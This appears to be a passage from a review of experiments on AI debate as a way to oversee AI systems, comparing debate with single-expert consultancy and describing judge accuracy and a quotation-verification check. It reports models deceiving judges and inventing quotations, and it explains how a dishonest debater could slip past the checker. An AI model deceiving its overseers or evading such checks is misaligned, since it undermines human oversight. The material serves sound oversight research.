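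Judges also scored poorly with consultancy. They averaged −1.24, but would have scored −1 by skipping the consultancy and giving each answer 50%. The penalty for extra rounds explains only about 0.2 of the −1.24. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always stated 74% confidence would have averaged about −0.83 before that penalty, so the rest of the shortfall comes from judges being too confident when they were wrong. Human debate was the only format with an average better than −1, and even there, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

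Debaters also revealed less evidence, on average 3.5% of a story, or roughly 970 characters, compared with 5.8% in consultancies with a person. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants have to keep quoting because a judge has little reason to believe their claims alone. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when an opponent who has read the story fails to refute it. Irving and colleagues' players relied on the same effect in the cat-or-dog game, where leaving a pixel unused amounted to conceding the point. Michael and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, for example by giving judges the same claim with and without an informed opponent, but it fits the finding that judges of debates were more accurate after reading fewer quotations.

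When GPT-4 argued, adding a second debater made no detectable difference to judges' accuracy. The model quoted much less than people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. It was also bad at deceiving judges. They reached the right verdict in 87% of consultancies in which GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, but in only 74% of those in which it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. These results are weak evidence about debates between current models, because the 2023 model argued too badly to mislead people much or to expose an opponent.

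Michael and colleagues read every human debate that ended in a wrong verdict. In 46% of them, the honest debater left out important evidence from the story, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument. In a quarter, the judge stopped after one round, before anyone could reply to the opening statements. Many of these mistakes look avoidable, for instance by requiring a second round.

The experiment was not tightly controlled. The team introduced consultancy in June, four months after the debates began, and the group of participants changed over time. Six of the 19 participants were on the research team. Michael and colleagues ran partial checks for such differences, but a larger experiment with random assignment would give firmer evidence that debate beats consultancy.

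### Does a more persuasive debater help the judge?

Khan and colleagues ran a larger study on the same kind of question, with models as the debaters. For their main results, they used GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023. As in Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge could rely on quotations that software had verified against the story.

The human part of the study used 47 questions and 21 judges, chosen from 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well. Over 953 judgments, these judges were right 78% of the time after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. Model judges were right 54% of the time after a consultancy, which is little better than guessing, and 76% after a debate. Debate's advantage for the human judges was statistically significant whether or not they could ask questions. However, because the judgments came from only 47 questions, the study covers fewer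 kinds of dispute than 953 judgments might suggest.

Khan and colleagues then asked what happens as debaters become more persuasive. To strengthen a debater, they had it write several versions of each argument, often 16, and had a second model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. The second model had not read the story, and neither model was told which answer was right. The researchers ranked 20 debaters of different strengths in a tournament, using the Elo rating system from chess.

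Debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. So when two copies of the same model debated each other, judges were more accurate if the model was more persuasive. In consultancies, however, picking the most convincing arguments made judges less accurate, because it helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. A developer who rewards a lone adviser for being convincing during training may therefore make its errors harder to catch.

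Part of the reason may be that stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and a story usually contains better quotations for the right answer. The models may also have been reluctant to lie. Khan and colleagues point out that developers had trained them with human feedback, which encourages honesty, and that debate might work less well with deceptive models. Persuasiveness had a weaker effect in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which tested debates on 128 questions from each of nine tasks, mostly with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater. Stronger debaters raised the judge's accuracy only modestly, and choosing the best of several arguments made little difference.

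Three of those nine tasks had an article that only the debaters could read. One used QuALITY, one used short articles that the judge might not need, and one used very difficult science questions whose answers the article explained. On these tasks, judges did better after a debate than with neither the article nor a debate, but worse than when they could read the article themselves. Both the benefit of debate over a hidden text and the loss from not seeing the whole text therefore extend beyond science fiction.

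Khan and colleagues expected judges to do better if they could question the debaters, because judges could direct the debate to whatever they were most unsure about. Human judges were exactly as accurate with questions as without them, and model judges were slightly less accurate with them. Extra rounds of debate did not help either, and model judges did best after one or two.

The judges' errors suggest why. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of every debate that a human judge had got wrong, and in 67% of them the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. Often it had left out a sentence from the story that would have proved the right answer or refuted the opponent. In 26% of these debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate by quoting at all, as with the absent bounty hunters. Debaters had ignored a judge's concern in only 5%. A judge who has not read the story does not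 know which sentence to ask for, so the debater has to find it.

Human judges could tell when their verdicts were unreliable. Discarding every verdict with a confidence below 75% would leave 65% of the questions, and the judges would be right on 94% of those. Pooling several judges' verdicts and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Model judges were overconfident, and some reversed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. To offset this order effect, the researchers ran each model judgment in both orders.

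These figures, too, come from an earlier generation of models. Better debaters would probably find more of the sentences that GPT-4-Turbo missed, but they might also make a better case for the wrong answer. The experiments show that debate can help both human judges and model judges of that period when every quotation is genuine.

### Consultancy as a comparison

How impressive these results are depends partly on whether consultancy is a fair comparison. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges did worse under consultancy than under debate in experiments where the consultant had the wrong answer half the time. If the consultant were right on 90% of questions, a judge who always agreed with it would also be right 90% of the time, and a debate in which judges reached 84% would be less accurate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also describes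 consultancy as probably a weak standard.

Still, an overseer usually does not know how often the adviser is right, and the questions that most need oversight may be those the adviser gets wrong. Consultancy shows how well a judge does when the adviser's choice of answer is not itself evidence that the answer is correct. Under that condition, debate has also kept its advantage when the debaters were specially trained. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were 9 points more accurate after a debate than after an ordinary consultancy, with 82.5% against 73.5% on easier questions and 65.7% against 56.7% on harder ones. Judges of the harder debates were still wrong about a third of the time.

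### Describing a picture to a judge who cannot see

In all the story experiments, the judge could rely on quotations. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, tested debates about images that the debaters could not show the judge. The debaters were four small models that could process both images and text, and the judge was a larger, text-only model. Each debater described the image in detail and then argued for its answer over two rounds.

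The judge could not compare a description with the image. It was instructed to rate each claim for relevance, plausibility and detail, and then to check whether the claim fitted the same debater's description. This check can catch a debater that contradicts itself, but not one that invents an object and mentions it consistently. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model with a false description could mislead the judge.

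Unlike Khan and colleagues, who assigned sides, they had each model defend its own answer. All four models first answered questions from three collections, covering everyday perception, mathematics with diagrams and college-level subjects. Two models debated a question only if their answers differed. The table gives each model's results on the questions where it disagreed with another model.

| Model | Correct by itself | Judge correct after consultancy | Judge correct after debate |
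|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |

The large gains for the weakest model are less impressive than they look, because its opponents were often right and a judge could improve on its answers just by siding with them. Qwen2.5-VL is a harder test because it was the most accurate of the four models. The judge's verdicts in its debates were 5.5 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL's own answers, which shows that the judge did more than defer to the best model. But consultancy alone achieved 4.9 of those points, so hearing an opponent added only 0.6. Where one debater was far better than the other, as when Qwen2.5-VL faced Molmo-O on the everyday perception questions, the verdicts were less accurate than the better model's own answers.

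The judge's ability may explain part of the gain. It had about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), compared with 7 billion for each debater, and its developers had trained it to reason step by step. It could sometimes have worked out the answer itself from a fair description of a diagram. In such cases, the debaters supply the missing facts and the judge does the reasoning. This arrangement is useful, but it differs from a weak judge supervising strong debaters.

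Debate did make persuasion track the truth more closely, and more accurate models won more of their debates. In consultancies, three of the four models convinced the judge much more often than they were right. These results are consistent with the argument that words alone cannot settle a missing fact, because that argument assumes debaters who have fixed sides and try to win. Here each model argued for what it had concluded from the image, and nobody had trained it to deceive the judge. A debater's words can inform the judge as long as the debater is trying to describe what it sees. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a model that has learned to win by any means.

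### Is a hidden text a fair stand-in for a more capable AI?

Critics object that these experiments don't test what debate is for. Debate is supposed to help people supervise systems that reason better than they do, but a judge who lacks the story may reason as well as the debaters. In Khan and colleagues' study, the strongest model judge was the same model as the debaters, so they differed only in their access to the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* calls the judge's limitation artificial. It argues that future AI systems will probably also exceed people in mathematics, logic, creativity and general knowledge, and that experiments that only hide a text cannot fully test the benefits that debate theory predicts.

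*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, adds persuasiveness to the list. A debater that is much more persuasive than the judge is discerning might win with a bad case, even if the judge could follow a good one. Debate often helps less when the judge and debaters have the same information. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) summarizes the earlier studies as showing that the judge then gains little. When nothing was hidden, Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges but had mixed results for AI judges.

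Experimenters can instead use a weaker model as the judge, but Google DeepMind warns in its report that such a judge may follow arguments too poorly for its verdicts to mean much. Hiding a text leaves the judge's reasoning intact, and experimenters know exactly what information the debaters have and the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues conclude that every available way to simulate the gap between debaters and judge is imperfect, including their own, which relied on scientific topics unfamiliar to the judges and on models that scored lower than the debaters on standard tests.

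A more direct reply is that many real oversight questions do depend on records the overseer has not read. The Google DeepMind report gives the example of an AI system that drafts a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it all, but a second system could point to a flaw in a few lines, which a person could then read and judge. An overseer who wants to know whether an AI system ran the tests it reported may likewise face a log too long to read. This overseer can reason well and lacks only the relevant lines. For such questions, a judge who cannot read the story is a fairly realistic model of the overseer, and the objection applies mainly to claims about debate over hard reasoning.

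But the stories are short compared with real records. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both say that debate might work differently with much larger bodies of evidence. A QuALITY story runs to about 5,000 words. A contract of 2,000 pages, at 500 words a page, is 200 times as long, and showing a judge 3.5% of it would mean showing 70 pages. A judge would have to decide from a far smaller share of the text, and the honest debater would have to search far more text for the line that matters. Choosing the right quotation was already the most common difficulty for honest debaters, even with these short stories.

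## Is it the argument or the added information that helps?

Debaters can help a judge who cannot see the text by reporting facts from it and by exposing what is false or weak in each other's cases. Both usually happen in the same transcript, so a rise in the judge's accuracy does not show which of them caused it.

Suppose the two advocates in the bridge dispute give the judge their documents but never argue. If the judge decides as well as after a full debate, the benefit came from the documents, and the overseer could have skipped the argument. Some experimenters have tried to separate the two effects by letting the judge see everything the debaters see, so any benefit from debate must come from the argument. Others give the judge evidence from both sides but stop the experts from answering each other.

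### Debates with and without a hidden article

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, from Google DeepMind, tested the same debate format on three tasks in which an article was hidden from the judge and six in which the judge could see everything. Those six covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and college-level questions about images. The four judge models ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the debater in the main experiments.

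Debate generally beat consultancy, with or without an article for the debaters to draw on. Whether it also beat the judge's unaided answer depended on whether they had an article. The table covers the text-only tasks.

| Judge | Debate compared with judging alone, article hidden | Debate compared with judging alone, everything visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
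| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | worse |

The researchers consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters. Debate clearly helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 when it gave them parts of an article, but helped little or not at all when they could already see everything. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the article. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks also differed in subject and difficulty. The models may also have lacked practice as judges, since developers usually train them to answer questions directly and seldom to judge debates.

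The researchers also read 24 debates in which the strongest judge chose wrongly even though it could see everything. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw, but the judge failed to use the objection. The other twelve were about common misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and one was impossible to settle without verified information from outside the debate, so a dispute can turn on missing facts even when nothing in the task is hidden from the judge.

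Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy, even though debaters in a one-round debate write at the same time and can't reply to each other. This suggests that debaters don't help the judge mainly by answering each other. The researchers also point to a result from Khan and colleagues' debates about hidden stories, where a judge that saw only the quotations did better than one that also saw the arguments. Parrish and colleagues had also found no significant benefit from adding arguments to quotations. In both studies, though, the judge still benefited from the debaters' search of the text.

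### A critic when the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues examined more closely what debate can add when the judge has all the facts. In their proposer-critic debate, one model writes a solution to a problem, and a second copy of the model, the critic, argues either that the solution is right or that it is wrong. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither condition requires a model to argue for an answer it considers false.

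Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which a model must work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. They could check every solution automatically, by running hidden tests on the programs and comparing the grids with the answer key. This let them measure how often the judge was right without relying on anyone's opinion.

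They scored judges by macro-F1 because simple accuracy can flatter a judge that approves nearly everything. For each of the two possible verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A judge can call a solution "correct" or "incorrect". For each verdict, precision is the share of solutions given that verdict that deserve it, and recall is the share of solutions deserving it that receive it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is about 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

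The table shows the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had itself worked through the solution, according to Elasky and colleagues' review of the transcripts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater / judge) | Change with debate | Judge checked for itself (consultancy / debate) |
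|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

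Debate produced a statistically significant gain in the first three pairings and no detectable gain in the last two. In the first pairing, about half of the gain depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. Under the original instructions, the judge had to treat the proposer's defence as biased and construct its own check, and it rejected too many correct solutions as a result. With simpler instructions, macro-F1 rose from 69.2 to 77.4 after a consultancy and only from 83.3 to 84.7 after a debate. That reduced debate's advantage to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more dependable figure. They did not repeat the logic tests with simpler instructions, so those gains might shrink too.

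When debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. To isolate the critic's effect, Elasky and colleagues compared judges who saw only the solution with judges who also saw the critic's opening statement. With the critic's statement, Qwen3.5-35B approved wrong solutions 35 percentage points less often, and Gemini 3 Flash 20.5 points less often. Opus 4.5, by contrast, rejected many correct solutions without the statement. Seeing it made Opus approve correct solutions 33.3 points more often, but also wrong ones 8.5 points more often.

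### When a judge can use a critic

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. It was not enough for the debater to be better at checking solutions than at writing them. Every debater was, even in pairings where debate did not help. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems but correctly assessed 76% to 91% of the solutions.

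In the two pairings without a gain, the critic had little or no advantage over the judge in assessing solutions. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic paired with Qwen3-4B was only 0.7 points better. The judges also did less of their own checking after seeing criticism, and tended to summarise it instead. Among the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, the share based on its own check fell from 82% after a consultancy to 31% after a debate, and to 16% when the judge saw only the critic's opening statement.

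*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example of each outcome. In one programming task, the program had to build a tree, a branching diagram of points, in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given total *s*. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than the number of points, *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, so the program would try to build some trees that cannot exist. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the task and approved the program. When a critic took part, it pointed out the correct minimum and described a case that would fail. The judge then worked out the minimum itself, tried three points with a total of 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

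In the other example, a program gave the right result for every positive whole number but the wrong one for zero. The critic pointed this out. The judge wrote a table that appeared to check zero, but the table relied on a special rule that was not in the program. The judge then confidently dismissed the objection. The transcript contained everything the judge needed, but the judge failed because it did not trace what the program would do.

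Telling the judge to reason more carefully may not help. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Google DeepMind researchers told their judges to reason step by step before deciding, and accuracy stayed the same or fell. They suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning from the debaters. Elasky and colleagues similarly report that their least capable judges made more reasoning errors when they did check. A judge therefore needs an objection small enough to check correctly.

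The critic showed the judge where to look, though it told the judge nothing about the problem that the judge could not have found alone. Elasky and colleagues tested how much this help depended on the judge's ability by rerunning the first pairing with a judge as large as the debaters. Macro-F1 after a consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while after a debate it rose only from 83.3 to 83.7. Debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. A stronger judge could find most of the errors without help, though a second look from an equally capable model still added a little.

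In the three successful pairings, the judges' macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critics'. An overseer who trusted the critic could have accepted its verdict without a judge. The judge is needed when the critic may be dishonest, but these critics argued only for what they had concluded, and Elasky and colleagues had not trained them to win. The results therefore show that a judge can use a good critic, but provide little evidence about whether it can resist a deceptive one.

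Replies between the debaters added no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with a version in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, both versions led to the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, and macro-F1 did not differ significantly. They suggest that an overseer who wants a single verdict can ask for one independent criticism and skip further rounds. The comparison does not show whether replies are useful in training, where a debater might learn to avoid claims that an opponent could refute.

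The evidence for the two conditions is weaker than the evidence for the gains. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, and in each one either both conditions held or both failed, so the experiment does not separate their effects. They may also have missed a gain of about 3 to 5 points in the pairings where they found none. They recommend testing both conditions on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on debate for the rest. When the judge cannot read the text, a critic who has read it will normally meet the first condition easily, because the judge starts out close to guessing. The second is harder to meet, because the judge needs some way to check the critic's claims about the text.

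### Two experts who never answer each other

Experimenters can use double consultancy to find out how much the exchange itself contributes. Two experts argue for opposite answers, but neither sees what the other has written. As in a debate, the judge reads both cases together before choosing an answer. The judge therefore has evidence for both sides but no rebuttals from either expert.

A team at New York University made this comparison in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using 433 hard questions from QuALITY about stories hidden from the judge. The experts were versions of the openly available Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the team had trained on earlier human judgments. They did this partly because the ordinary version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants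 were right only half the time. Each expert made two statements, and software marked the quotations that matched the story. The judge's accuracy, averaged over several stages of training, was as follows.

| What the judge read | Judge correct |
|---|---|
| One expert arguing for one answer | 68% |
| Each expert separately, with the two judgments averaged | 72% |
| Both experts together, neither having seen the other's case | 75% |
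| A debate | 77% |

Debate was 9 points more accurate than a single consultancy, and double consultancy achieved 7 of those points. Four of those 7 came from taking both cases into account, even when the judge read them separately. A judge who has read both can see which side has better evidence, instead of having to decide whether one case is strong enough to believe on its own. The other 3 points came from reading the two cases side by side.

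The exchange can account for at most the remaining 2 points, and those may have another cause. The team had trained the consultants to persuade a judge without an opponent and the debaters to beat one, so the two groups also wrote different opening statements. In a separate test, the judge was as accurate after one round of debate, in which neither debater could reply to the other, as after two. The team found statements in the transcripts that looked like refutations, but little evidence that they affected the judge's decisions.

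This fits the comparison between tasks with and without an article. When the judge lacks the text, most of the benefit of a debate comes from hearing evidence for both answers. But the 8-billion-parameter model in the New York University experiment may have been bad at refuting an opponent, so the experiment cannot show how much a more capable model's replies would help.

Elasky and colleagues also tried a form of double consultancy on their programming tasks, with less success. Adding a second consultant did not significantly improve the judgments of Qwen3.5-35B, and it lowered the macro-F1 of Qwen3-4B from 69.4 to 63.8. The design explains much of the difference, because extra text helps a judge only if it bears on whether the disputed answer is right. In the New York University experiment, the two experts had to defend opposite answers, so evidence for one was evidence against the other.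 Elasky and colleagues' consultants each wrote and defended their own program without examining the other's, so the judge read twice as much advocacy but no criticism of either program.

### What debaters learn from having an opponent

An opponent may still matter in training, because it affects which evidence the debaters learn to use. The New York University team had its model write two versions of a speech, estimated how confident the judge would be in that side after each, and trained the model to favour the version with the higher estimate. The debaters trained against copies of themselves, while the consultants trained without an opponent. Neither group's training used the correct answers.

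Both the debaters and the consultants became more persuasive during training. The debating model's win rate against other versions from the same training run rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points when it read these debates, although the judge model had not changed. Its accuracy did not rise as the consultants became more persuasive.

The debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words after training than before. The consultants quoted 70% less, although their results varied so much that this difference was barely significant. By the end of training, 98% of what a consultant quoted in its second speech repeated its first. The debaters' success also carried over better to a different judge, GPT-4o, which had no special training. The two judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants, where 1 would be perfect agreement.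 This suggests that the consultants had partly learned what convinced one judge.

A likely explanation is that an unsupported claim looks weak beside an opponent's quotation. A lone consultant has no opponent to be compared with and can win by repeating itself. Debate may therefore help a judge even if the debaters' replies to each other don't directly affect the verdict, because competition encourages both sides to show the judge more of the hidden text. However, the gain was small and depended on the judge being able to recognise genuine quotations. If the judge couldn't, competition might reward a debater for inventing more detail.

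### Does consultancy force experts to argue for falsehoods?

An ordinary consultant is wrong half the time and may also have to defend an answer it does not believe. Elasky and colleagues call the second problem forced false advocacy and say it can make consultancy artificially weak. In a debate with assigned sides, one debater must also defend a falsehood, but the judge always hears someone defend the right answer.

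In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The Google DeepMind researchers estimated how well this works from the sessions in which a consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. They compared these sessions with debates in which one side defended its own choice and the other had to oppose it. The consultants would have chosen correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the questions about images.

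Debate lost its usual advantage over consultancy. When the article was hidden from judges, they were more accurate after open consultancy than after open debate. When judges could see everything, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, while weaker judges did better with consultancy. Judges who agreed with the consultant were usually right, but in a debate the opponent must always disagree, which gives judges reasons to reject correct answers.

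But the judges were poor at noticing when a consultant had chosen wrongly. They did this much better after a debate, though they also rejected more correct answers. Suppose an expert is right on 88 of 100 questions. After hearing the expert alone, a judge accepts 84 of the 88 right answers and rejects 2 of the 12 wrong ones, for 86 correct verdicts. After a debate, the judge accepts 78 right answers and rejects 6 wrong ones, for 84. The judge is correct more often after hearing the expert alone, but a developer using those verdicts as rewards would reinforce 10 wrong answers instead of 6. Whether open consultancy or debate is better therefore depends on how much more harm a wrongly accepted answer does than a wrongly rejected one.

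Elasky and colleagues' comparison avoids the problem because its consultants defended solutions they had written themselves and its critics were free to agree. Debate still did better in three of the five pairings, so its advantage cannot come entirely from consultants being forced to defend false answers. Those experiments had no hidden text, though, so they do not show whether the same is true when the debate is about one.

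### Facts from the web and from memory

In a debate about science or current events, the deciding fact may be on the web or in what a model learned during training. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested such debates on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated whether each claim was true over three rounds, and human judges could question them. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease. The other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

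For each claim, Rahman and colleagues collected web pages that supported the truth and others that contained misinformation, and both sides could cite them. GPT-4o had expanded the short extracts from the search results, so part of what the debaters cited was written by a model. The judges could not open any of the sources, so the evidence was unverified by the standard used in the story debates. Yet some of the model judges were told to count evidence as verified if it came with a web address, whether or not anyone had checked that the page supported the claim.

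Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% after it, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% when they heard from a single consultant. The consultancies show the risk of hearing only one side. When a consultant was wrong and the judge had started out right, the judge kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time. Consultants with the right answer corrected 74.7% of the judges who had started out wrong.

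Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views. For sceptical judges it was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. All 68 judges began with consultancies. Rahman and colleagues then invited 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges were also more experienced by then. Judges' accuracy was similar at the start of the consultancies and the debates, so the selected judges did not simply know more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at using what they heard.

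The experiment also cannot separate the effect of argument from that of added information. A debate gave the judge evidence from two collections of sources, while a consultancy gave evidence for only one answer. To isolate the effect of argument, Rahman and colleagues would have needed a double consultancy or a group that read the sources' main points without any debate.

Rahman and colleagues also used language models as judges. Some received a description of a real participant's background and beliefs, which the debaters also knew. Judges with these descriptions reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without one. The researchers repeated the model tests, without human judges, on 184 claims about climate change. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer again sharply reduced accuracy, while debates gave steadier results. Accuracy on this set is hard to interpret because a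 judge could have been right about 80% of the time by calling every claim true.

Carro and colleagues came closer to testing debate from memory. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One question was whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 had been on a commercial flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues report giving the debaters an assigned statement, the rules and the earlier rounds. They mention no documents, search tools or system of checked quotations like the one in the story debates, so a participant who did not know the answer apparently had to rely on what the debaters said.

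Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. Participants started below 50% because Carro and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers with right and wrong general beliefs about each topic, and wrote false statements that fitted the wrong beliefs. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Each condition had about 100 people, so the 8.9-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could be due to chance, and the rise after debate is firmer evidence than that comparison.

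If a debate teaches the judge facts about a topic, it should also help with related questions. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking some participants about a different point from the one debated. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, nearly the same as those who answered the debated question, but not significantly better than guessing. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy. After reading a debate, groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. They had all read the same debate, so they had no new evidence to share.

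Most of the model judges had less to learn. The table shows their accuracy before and after a debate when Carro and colleagues had not assigned them a belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

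Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. Their questions were about facts probably in the models' training data, so most judges already knew the answers, and a debate could more easily confuse than inform them. But in Khan and colleagues' debates, no judge could have known what happened in the hidden story.

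Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to begin with a right or wrong general belief. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when its belief was right and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was wrong. It apparently used the debate to defend its starting view. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with wrong beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

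The participants learned something from claims they could not check, probably because these debaters did not lie as well as they could have. Carro and colleagues feared that models trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position, so they required each debater to stick to its assigned line of argument. The participants could also compare what they read with what they already knew. For example, someone who vaguely remembers passengers flying on Concorde can use that memory to judge a debater's claim about a commercial flight. Like Adhikari and Lapata's image debates, this result is weak evidence about debaters trained to win.

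### What to compare a debate with

To find out why a debate helped, an experimenter can put the same questions to the judge under different conditions, assigning judges at random and keeping the amount of text similar wherever experts speak. A fair test needs at least these:

- **The judge alone.** This shows what the judge already knows or can guess, which was a great deal for most of Carro and colleagues' models.
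- **The judge with the full record.** This shows how much accuracy the judge loses by not having the facts.
- **The evidence without the arguments.** The judge sees the debaters' quotations or documents and nothing else, so any further gain from the full debate comes from the arguments.
- **One expert, in two versions.** In one, the experimenter assigns the answer. In the other, the expert chooses it, so the comparison does not depend on forcing experts to argue for falsehoods.
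- **Two experts who never see each other's case.** The judge hears both sides, but without any exchange between them.
- **Opening statements only.** Comparing these with the full debate shows whether the debaters' replies are worth their cost.
- **The same debate with nothing hidden.** The Google DeepMind researchers prepared a set of graduate-level science questions in this way, with one version in which only the debaters saw an expert's explanation and another in which nobody did. Using the same questions keeps differences in subject from being mistaken for an effect of the hidden facts.

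## Stopping invented evidence

Language models do invent evidence when they debate. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters' speeches included quotations of more than seven words that had no overlap with the story, and weaker debaters produced more of them. The judge could discount the invented quotations because software had already compared each quotation with the story. The main experiments with hidden stories all used such a check, so their results depend on it.

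### How the quotation check works

Khan and colleagues' check has five steps:

1. The debater puts a tag around any words it presents as coming from the story.
2. The software strips punctuation and capital letters from both the quotation and the story, then searches the story for the quotation.
3. If it finds an exact match, it labels the quotation as verified. If not, it labels the quotation as unverified.
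4. The judge receives the labelled speech, and so do both debaters in the next round. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow.
5. The judge follows instructions to trust only verified quotations.

If a debater puts words in ordinary quotation marks without the tag, the software does not check them, and the judge should treat them as unverified.

The debaters knew about the check, and their instructions encouraged them to point out when an opponent offered no quotations. When Khan and colleagues strengthened a debater by picking its most convincing draft, the software labelled the quotations before they picked. A draft with a quotation that failed the check probably looked weak, which may be why the stronger debaters used more verified quotations.

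The software checks only whether the words of a quotation exactly match the source. If an honest debater gets one word wrong, the software marks a real sentence as unverified. A dishonest debater can turn a question into a statement, because the software ignores the question mark, and can begin or end a quotation wherever doing so helps their case.

### Getting the judge to use the labels

Labels help only if the judge takes them into account, and at first Khan and colleagues' model judge did not. In a test on debates about 150 questions, the researchers changed only the labels. They removed the labels from some transcripts, and in others they marked one side's verified quotations as unverified. Under its original instructions, the judge was about equally accurate with or without these changes, so it was giving quotations marked unverified as much weight as those marked verified.

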